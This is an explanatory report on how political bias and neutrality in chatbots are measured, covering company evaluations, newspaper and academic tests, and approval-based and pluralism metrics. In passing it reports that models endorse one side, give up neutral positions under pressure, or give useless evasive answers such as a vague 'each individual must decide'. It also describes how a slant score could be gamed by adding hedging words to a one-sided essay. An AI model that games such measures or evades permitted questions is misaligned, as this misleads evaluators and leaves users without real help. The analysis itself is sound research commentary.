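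In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tested two of the models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and judges from other companies passed 34 to 36 pairs for each model. This result is compatible with a score of 99 percent but does little to confirm it, because the site's test had a different design from Anthropic's and used so few pairs that the true rate could be as low as 82 percent.

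A score that high also makes it hard to distinguish between models, since a model that scores 99 percent fails only about 14 of the 1,350 pairs. Anthropic's test covers mainly US politics. It grades a single reply to a short prompt, so a model could pass nearly every pair and still drift toward one side in a long conversation.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer against a fixed standard instead of comparing two answers. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. They run from liberal to conservative, with an emotionally charged version at each end. On immigration, the charged liberal question mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks about sending the military. Under this standard, the model may match the user's tone,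 but its reasoning, facts and coverage should stay neutral.

GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, judges each answer on five axes:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
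- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasizing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one.
- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the two GPT-5 models it tested reduced bias by about 30 percent. A score of 0.1 could come from a few badly slanted answers or from small faults in many, so it does not mean that a tenth of the answers are biased. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

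The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. When bias appeared, it was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This could mean that the models lean left or that the liberal questions used stronger language, since there is no obvious way to make questions from opposite sides equally charged.

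Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead targets particular behaviors, such as acting as if the model had opinions or amplifying a user's emotional language. OpenAI's axes do serve as a working definition, but only asymmetric coverage directly concerns the balance between viewpoints. The others mostly concern how ChatGPT treats the user and whether it presents opinions as its own. Of the two companies' tests, OpenAI's comes closer to measuring endorsement, because it penalizes a model for stating an opinion as its own.

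OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were the same, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal about 0.17 percent of the political ones, which is still small but seventeen times as high.

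A high score mainly shows that a company has met its own standard, because each company chose its own questions, wrote its own definition of a good answer and used its own model as the main judge. Anthropic also trains Claude on traits that closely resemble those that score well on its test. This doesn't make the scores false, and Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test.

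In a less flattering outside test, researchers at Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed, but that figure includes factual errors and poor choice of sources as well as bias, so it is not a rate of political bias.

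### The Washington Post test

The best-known outside test appeared in *The Washington Post* in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions from a Dartmouth and Stanford study to the models behind several chatbots. The published percentages imply there were 30 questions. The system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a 9th-grade reading level and prohibited both the first person and a title for "the essay". A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

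OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was in between, with 43 percent left-only and 57 percent two-sided answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-only answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

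OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic replied that the test did not reflect ordinary use, in which Claude has more room for context. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the *Post* asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable.

A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the results on an online forum. With the *Post*'s instructions, the critic got similar results. For example, 38.0 percent of Claude's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The critic then removed the word limit, the rest of the instructions and finally the questions about fringe positions. The table shows the share of left-only answers.

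| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication, no instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Replication, no instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A limit of 30 words leaves room for about one argument, so the test resembles a forced choice. The critic also found signs that the word "essay" in an instruction encouraged the models to argue for one side, though the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

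The fringe questions raise a separate problem. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the *Post* treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. The percentages are consistent with 19 questions remaining, each asked five times. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 36 of its 55 answers to the 11 dropped questions. Adding arguments like the one for conquest would not obviously have improved those answers.

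The replication shows that the 80 percent figure doesn't describe how GPT-5.5 answers an ordinary question. The *Post*'s comparison between models still has some value, because the 30-word limit made balance harder for every model, yet Gemini usually fitted in both sides and GPT-5.5 did so far less often.

### What the stricter scoring found

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again by stricter criteria. Under the first criterion, an answer leaned left if it showed any preference for the left-leaning arguments or failed to give the right-leaning ones serious consideration. By that standard, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, even with no instructions and no fringe questions. For Claude, the figure was 29.5 percent, and all of those answers still gave serious consideration to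 right-leaning views.

The second criterion was the overall leaning of the answer, taking into account its evidence, framing, concessions and final recommendation. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 67.4 percent were rated at least somewhat left of center, though only 10.5 percent were rated solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1 percent were rated even-handed and 15.8 percent center-left, with none solidly left.

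GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1 percent of these answers and leaned left in 72.6 percent, so at least 53.7 percent did both. The *Post*'s method exaggerated how one-sided GPT-5.5's usual answers are, but it would also have counted any answer that mentioned both sides as balanced, even if the answer leaned toward one of them.

### Writing about Swedish politics

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice applications, added 10 of its own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. An earlier project had based these tasks on real users' requests. Each combination had three versions, one presented as neutral, one asking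 why the proposal is a good idea and one asking why it is a bad idea, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, or a refusal. The table shows on how many of the 107 issues at least half of a model's texts fell into one category when the prompt was neutral. The last column shows the average correlation between a model's positions on the issues and those of the other five models.

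| Model | Neutral | Only for the proposal | Correlation with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The researchers' English example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favor. They caution that support for the proposals does not indicate an ideology, because some are left-wing and others right-wing.

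Grok differed from the other models mainly on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it scored 1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged almost exactly zero. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (1.92). The other models averaged about 0.8 on both proposals, although the first would extend gender recognition and the second would undo an existing reform. They seem to have agreed with both because the prompts invited agreement. That can't explain Grok's scores, because it took the conservative side whether that meant supporting the proposal or opposing it.

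In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researcher Moa Johansson connects Grok's positions to Elon Musk's stated wish for the chatbot to be closer to his own political views. The study did not test where those positions came from.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost equally close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers conclude that no model clearly favored a party.

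The distance measure makes neutral models hard to place. The voting advice applications code each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A model that scored zero on every issue would be 1 point from a party that always chose the milder answers and 2 points from one that always chose the stronger answers, whatever either party stood for. GPT, which wrote mostly neutral texts, was about 1.52 points from both the Social Democrats and the Center Party. GPT's closeness to those parties may therefore show only that they chose milder answers.

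The evidence that models will write for either side is better. On average, the models complied with 83 to 93 percent of requests for a text in favor and 97 to 99 percent of requests for a text against. These rates don't measure the quality of the arguments. They also depend on Gemini's classifications, which the researchers had not finished checking against human judgments.

### A model that argues both sides and picks one

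A model could argue both sides of a handgun ban equally well and still recommend the ban whenever users ask for its choice. Paired essays can't detect this. Anthropic's test also includes opinion questions, but the judge compares the depth and evidence of the two answers. It might therefore grade a well-reasoned "yes" to a ban and an equally well-reasoned "no" to repealing it as even-handed, although both answers favor the ban.

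The rescored answers from GPT-5.5 suggest that this gap matters in practice. So does a benchmark from the company Vetto, which puts models under sustained rhetorical pressure. Refusing to endorse a side and keeping a stable position were the hardest requirements for every model. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 percent, the lowest of the five models listed. Yet a Gemini model was the most balanced in the *Post*'s test, so presenting both sides doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will resist pressure to choose one.

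One reply is that users rarely ask a model to choose. Anthropic's analysis before the midterms found that only about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for, or about 2 percent of conversations about elections or voting. Users more often asked where the candidates stood. If that is how people use chatbots, the quality of a model's explanations matters more than its hidden preference.

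That reply is weaker for obscure contests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about those contests, so a consistent preference in the model's answers could influence them more. A tester could cover both uses by asking directly for a recommendation after every pair of essays and checking whether the recommendations favor one side.

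### Judges that share the lean they grade

If most language models lean left, a judge model may have the same lean as the model it grades. In the published tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 thinking each graded their own answers.

A judge's political lean could make a balanced model look slanted or a slanted model look balanced. A judge that favors gun control would rate the essay for a ban above an equally good essay against it, making a balanced model look left-leaning. But a judge that scores "gun safety" as neutral wording, or does not penalize a summary for leaving out self-defense, would give a slanted answer a passing grade. Checking only whether the judge has a lean would not show which error is larger.

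Anthropic replies that judges from different companies mostly agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. These rates are less impressive because most pairs pass, and two judges who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Judges with the same blind spot will also agree about the answers it affects.

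When Anthropic compared GPT-5 and Claude as judges on a sample of 250 prompts, their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, or in which one answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Llama 4's score of 66 percent therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge applies the rules.

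The critic of the *Post* test found a similar disagreement between graders. Claude Fable 5 sometimes labeled an answer two-sided when it discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, while GPT-5.6 Sol labeled it left-only. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same label as GPT-5.6 Sol in about 90 percent of those cases, and the critic checked 20 by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. GPT-5.6 Sol had also matched 178 of 180 of the *Post*'s own labels.

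These checks make large errors unlikely, at least in English, though judge models also disagree across languages. They don't show that conservatives would accept the verdicts. To show that, a tester would have to get people from both sides to grade a sample of the same answers, then report each side's grades separately.

### When experts agree and parties don't

The hardest disagreement is over what counts as a lean. Suppose a model says that tariffs usually harm the economy of the country that imposes them. The critic of the *Post* test argues that the evidence for this is ample and that most Republicans cited it proudly before Donald Trump changed the party's position. A test that codes opposition to tariffs as left-leaning would show the model moving left when only the party's position had changed. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* also notes that models focused on accuracy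 can appear biased when the facts favor one side. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements showed a similar left lean.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both let a model report a scientific finding without inventing an opposing case. Anthropic wants several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. But someone has to decide which questions are settled, and a developer whose staff mostly share one outlook may consider too many settled.

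Expert agreement about facts also rarely settles what a government should do. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the study that supplied the *Post*'s questions, told the newspaper that on most political questions "you have to take the facts" and then add your values. Economists might agree that a steel tariff costs consumers more than steelworkers gain, but a voter could still want it to protect a town that depends on steel. If a model's answer goes beyond reporting the cost and concludes that the tariff should be repealed, it also includes a judgment about how much the town matters.

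Appeals to expertise can therefore justify only some of the one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test. They might excuse an answer on tariffs that discussed only the economic effects. They are a much weaker defense of one-sided answers on the death penalty and the Electoral College. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Research can inform both debates, but it can't determine whether a murderer deserves to die or how much weight small states should have.

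A test could grade an answer's factual claims separately from its treatment of value questions. For an answer on gun laws, the judge would check the evidence for the claim that background checks reduce gun deaths, and would give no credit for false balance. It would then check whether the answer treats the choice between safety and gun owners' freedom as open. An answer could fail one part and pass the other, and a single left-right score wouldn't show which part it failed.

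## Tests that ask people on both sides

A judge model might rate an answer on gun laws as neutral when gun owners would call it slanted. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford therefore asked people to judge the answers. The *Washington Post* later took its questions from their study. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

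### Perceived slant

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Participants compared answers head to head and judged their partisan slant, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person. A slant score of zero means people saw a model as neutral, and a negative score means they saw it as favoring Democrats.

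*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which were seen as close to neutral.

The Democrats' ratings are more convincing than the Republicans'. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left lean, but not why Democrats saw one too.

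For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an argument for abolition on the grounds that an execution rules out a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning. A Google model that had been told to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and included the fact that US states remain divided.

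Telling models to be neutral reduced the slant that readers perceived, particularly Republican readers, and readers rated the neutral answers as better. The models could evidently give more balanced answers but did not by default. However, the neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". If readers respond to those words rather than to the arguments, a developer could lower a model's slant score by having it add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided essay.

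The researchers repeated the test on models released by late summer 2025. Readers saw all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left. Less than a year later, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test, so these rankings go out of date quickly.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers scored them as unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. The finding may be partly circular, since readers may call an answer neutral because they like it.

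A model can also avoid seeming slanted by giving useless answers. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that each individual must decide.

### Maximum equal approval

A stricter standard requires people on both sides to like the answer and see no slant in it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

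The proposal also rejects the standard that a neutral model should never change anyone's political opinions. A developer could train a model to meet that standard by measuring users' voting intentions before and after a conversation and penalizing any shift. But the resulting model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formal definition and tested it. They argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, so both sides' approval is the thing to measure. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s₁(x, y)* and *s₂(x, y)* be the two sides' approval scores, from 0 to 1. One answer beats another if at least one side likes it more and neither side likes it less. The answers that nothing beats form the Pareto frontier,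 *P(x)*, and the neutral answer is the most equal one among them:

*neutral answer = the y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|*

Suppose a tester collects approval scores for four answers to a question about gun laws:

| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues mainly for stricter laws | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Summarizes both sides | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
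| Gives a vague reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Argues mainly against stricter laws | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Both sides approve of the vague reply equally, but both prefer the summary, so the vague reply is not on the frontier. The other three answers are on the frontier because switching from any one of them to another would lower one side's approval. The summary wins because it has the smallest approval gap of the three.

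The winner depends on which answers the tester tries. Without the summary, no answer would beat the vague reply, so the vague reply would win. If the tester instead added an answer with scores of 0.90 and 0.66, both sides would prefer it to the summary, and the new answer would win despite a gap of 0.24. In theory, a model could write endless small variations, and one of the answers on the frontier would have exactly equal approval from both sides, but people can rate only a few answers.

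### What people on each side approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 US issues on which people disagree about values. For each issue, they used a survey question to sort participants into two sides. The question on guns was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The researchers then adapted ten prompts per issue, almost all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones from either side.

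Each prompt received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and then combined the two into a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. The order of the sides varied by prompt.

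The 7,434 participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The main score measures how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 for "strongly disagree" through 0.5 for "neither" to 1 for "strongly agree". The table shows the average score for each side and the number of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

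| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is encouraging but modest, since an answer also scores 0.60 with a group if 40 percent choose "agree" and the rest choose "neither". The scores are averages over ten prompts, and each answer received only about 19 ratings, split between two sides, which is too few to find the best answer to a particular prompt. The study therefore identifies the best kind of answer for an issue, while the formal definition concerns a single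 prompt.

People approved of the balanced answer slightly less than one that argued only for their side. Approval was about 8 percent lower on average for each side, but 26 percent lower for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent lower for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

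Liberals liked every default answer except Grok's more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT's. Replacing GPT's default with the balanced answer would raise conservative approval by 0.08 and lower liberal approval by 0.03. A company whose users are mostly liberal would therefore have a small commercial reason to keep the default.

Grok's default answers resemble the vague reply in the invented example. On average, the two sides approved of them almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answer, and Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. Liberals liked them more than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

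Participants also rated whether each answer was fair. They found an answer arguing only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. On average, agreement that the answer was fair was no more than 2 percent lower for the balanced answer. Testers therefore need to survey both sides, because if they surveyed only one, they could easily mistake an answer that agrees with participants for a fair one.

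The study also sorted people by their position on each issue, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared political parties. This matters because many participants held both liberal and conservative positions. In particular, people's views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to their views on other issues.

### Counting the groups that feel represented

Two sides may not cover everyone's views. Someone who wants background checks but no ban on any type of gun could feel that neither paragraph of a balanced answer represents them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts people into however many groups their opinions form and counts how many an answer represents.

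Participants rate how well an answer represents their own perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). The answer covers a group if the group's average rating is at least 4. For a model *M* and question *x*:

*coverage(M, x) = groups with an average of at least 4 / all groups*

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. If five groups give an answer average ratings of 4.3, 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9, the answer covers the first two groups, so its coverage is 0.40. A weighted version counts people instead of groups. If those two groups contained 70 percent of the participants, the weighted coverage would be 0.70.

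The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 from the study of perceived slant and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words, rated eight models' answers to the same questions, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Participants approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups, so the groups' opinions differ, though they overlap.

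The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and only Gemma 3 27B differed clearly from the average. Even if any of the eight models' answers could count for each group, the combined score would be 0.69. On the weighted measure, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on each question.

The gun question had the same wording as the one Stray and colleagues used to sort people into sides. Participants fell into six groups. The largest, with 61 percent of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Seven of the eight models covered none of the groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the largest group and a group of about 5 percent that wanted some regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights, so its coverage was 0.33, or 0.66 when weighted by group size.

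A model can get a low score by leaving out views that very few people hold. The published percentages imply that 59 people answered the gun question, so the group of 5 percent had only three members. On a question about firing government workers, the program found 19 groups among 59 people. The 15 groups that o4-mini failed to cover contained 17 people, so at least 13 of those groups had only one member each. The weighted score is more informative in such cases. On this question, o4-mini's weighted score was 0.71 and its unweighted score was 0.21.

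The cutoff also turns small differences into large ones, and it treats a group averaging 3.9 the same as one averaging 1. Lowering the cutoff to as low as 3.6 left the top three models unchanged, but the order of the others was less stable.

### Why the measures rank answers differently

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared OvertonScores with perceived slant for the seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies. Models that represented more groups tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. But with only seven models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are also compatible with no relationship or a positive one.

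Whatever the true correlation, the two measures reward different things. Consider three invented answers to the gun question:

| Answer | Perceived slant | Approval from each side | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that the issue is complex | None | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 of 6 |
| Gives each side one paragraph | None | 0.69 and 0.68 | 2 of 6 |
| Explains six positions, four of which favor new restrictions | Toward Democrats | 0.64 and 0.55 | 6 of 6 |

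The first two answers score equally well on the slant measure, the second does best on maximum equal approval, and the third does best on the OvertonScore. Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly explain their result by noting that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views, and that an answer that includes several views can seem biased. Stray and colleagues add that including one group's perspective may reduce another group's approval, and that long answers are harder to read.

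The measures also require different levels of approval. An average rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on Stray and colleagues' scale. On average, neither side rated any of their default answers, or the balanced answer, that highly. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but an answer that both sides mildly approve of could easily have an OvertonScore of zero.

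Later models fit the negative pattern. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a judge model to estimate scores for three later models on the political questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score of the 11 models, at 0.19, and Grok 4 had the second highest, at 0.35. Readers had rated Google's models the most neutral and, in the 2025 rerun, had rated Grok the most slanted.

### Training a model to cover more views

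Developers can also train models for coverage, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does with several small models. The model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarizes them for the user. A separate program compares the list with a set of reference perspectives and pairs matching entries one to one, so that a vague sentence can't count as several views. If the list matches three of five references, its coverage is 0.6. The model gets a higher reward for higher coverage.

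The model also earns a smaller reward for keeping its perspectives distinct from one another. When the researchers removed that reward, answers kept getting longer during training instead of stabilizing in length, because a longer list had more chances to match a reference.

On a version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.428. The untrained model scored 0.337 even when the prompt asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 0.441 with such a prompt. On the political questions alone, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.265 to 0.363.

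It is less clear whether people would feel better represented. A language model wrote the reference perspectives, and people only reviewed them, so the training rewards matching one model's account of what people think. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also estimated the benchmark scores.

The evidence for such judges is weaker than a reported rank correlation of 0.88 suggests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that correlation between human scores and those of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. Comparing all eight of the judge's published scores with the human scores gives a correlation of only 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The judge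 overrated Claude by 0.10, slightly more than Qwen3-8B gained from training. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge only to narrow down candidates before a test with people.

### Whether approval is a good standard

People may approve of false balance. Suppose strong evidence showed that a gun law saves lives, but many of the law's opponents did not believe it. An answer that stated the evidence plainly might get approval scores of 0.80 from supporters and 0.45 from opponents, while one that described the evidence as disputed might get 0.66 and 0.64. Maximum equal approval would favor the second answer, even though it is less accurate.

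Stray and colleagues expect the standard to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. In this example, supporters do object, lowering their approval from 0.80 to 0.66, but the misleading answer still wins. Their reasoning also fails if both sides share a false belief. They present the idea as a hypothesis for future work. Their study could not test it, because they deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

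They also argue that most real controversies involve values, and that people often disagree about which sources to trust and what the evidence shows. That supports using approval to judge answers to value questions, but a tester would still have to check factual claims separately.

The tester also has to choose which groups to include. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of sides, *k*, and representing every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With five sides and 1,000 people, a group of 200 would qualify. But the tester still has to choose *k*, and with two sides, a group would need half the population to be guaranteed representation.

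Equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one, so if 90 percent of a country supports a gun law, the remaining 10 percent have an equal say over which answer counts as neutral. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities, though their formula can also weight each side by its size. They acknowledge the objection that treating unequal groups equally can preserve an existing imbalance of power, but reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that favoring either side would drive the other to a different source of information.

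An average can also hide disagreement within a side. If half the opponents of stricter gun laws are hunters who rate an answer 0.90, and the other half want no restrictions and rate it 0.40, the side's average is a fairly good 0.65. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* shows that a model can match a whole population's answers perfectly while getting every subgroup wrong. By October 2026, that survey had found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met its criteria, and none compared countries or subgroups.

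Both the approval study and the OvertonScore study recruited only Americans, through the online platform Prolific. Stray and colleagues had to raise the payment to find enough conservatives, and most of their participants were women. Their definition does not require a left-right axis, so testers could apply it in a country with eight parties. But they would have to choose new issues, sides and survey questions, and an answer that Americans on both sides accept might satisfy nobody there.

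## Whether a neutral result survives a change of wording, language or user

A model may answer a question about gun laws in a way that both sides accept when it is asked in English, but favor one side when it is asked in Turkish or when the user has mentioned owning a rifle. A meta-perspective should not shift like this, because it describes the dispute from outside, and the dispute between gun owners and campaigners is the same whether the user writes "gun control" or "gun safety". If the model's account moves toward the side whose phrase the user chose, the phrase has probably given more weight to that side's authors, as it did in the invented gun-law corpus.

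A model that recommends a handgun ban to everyone in every language is stable but not neutral. Some changes in a model's answers are also legitimate. A question in Japanese about gun laws is probably about Japan's laws, and a good answer would differ from one about Texas. A change in the answer counts against a meta-perspective when the user is still asking the same thing. Questionnaire scores shift with paraphrasing, and the *Post*'s 30-word limit made GPT-5.5 look much more one-sided, so a neutral result from one fixed prompt also needs checking with other prompts.

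### Words that belong to one side

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

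The paired terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal immigrants" stresses lawbreaking, so a small shift could be a reasonable response to a slightly different question, but a complete reversal is harder to defend.

The researchers also tried questions with opposing premises, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The average difference was larger, at 1.14 points, but the scoring of the multiple-choice version inflates it. Models rated one statement from each side, and the researchers reversed the score for one of them, so a model that strongly agreed with both would score 5 on one and 1 on the other without changing its opinion. The effect was also strong in free-text answers, which do not have this flaw.

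### Placing a neutral text between two one-sided ones

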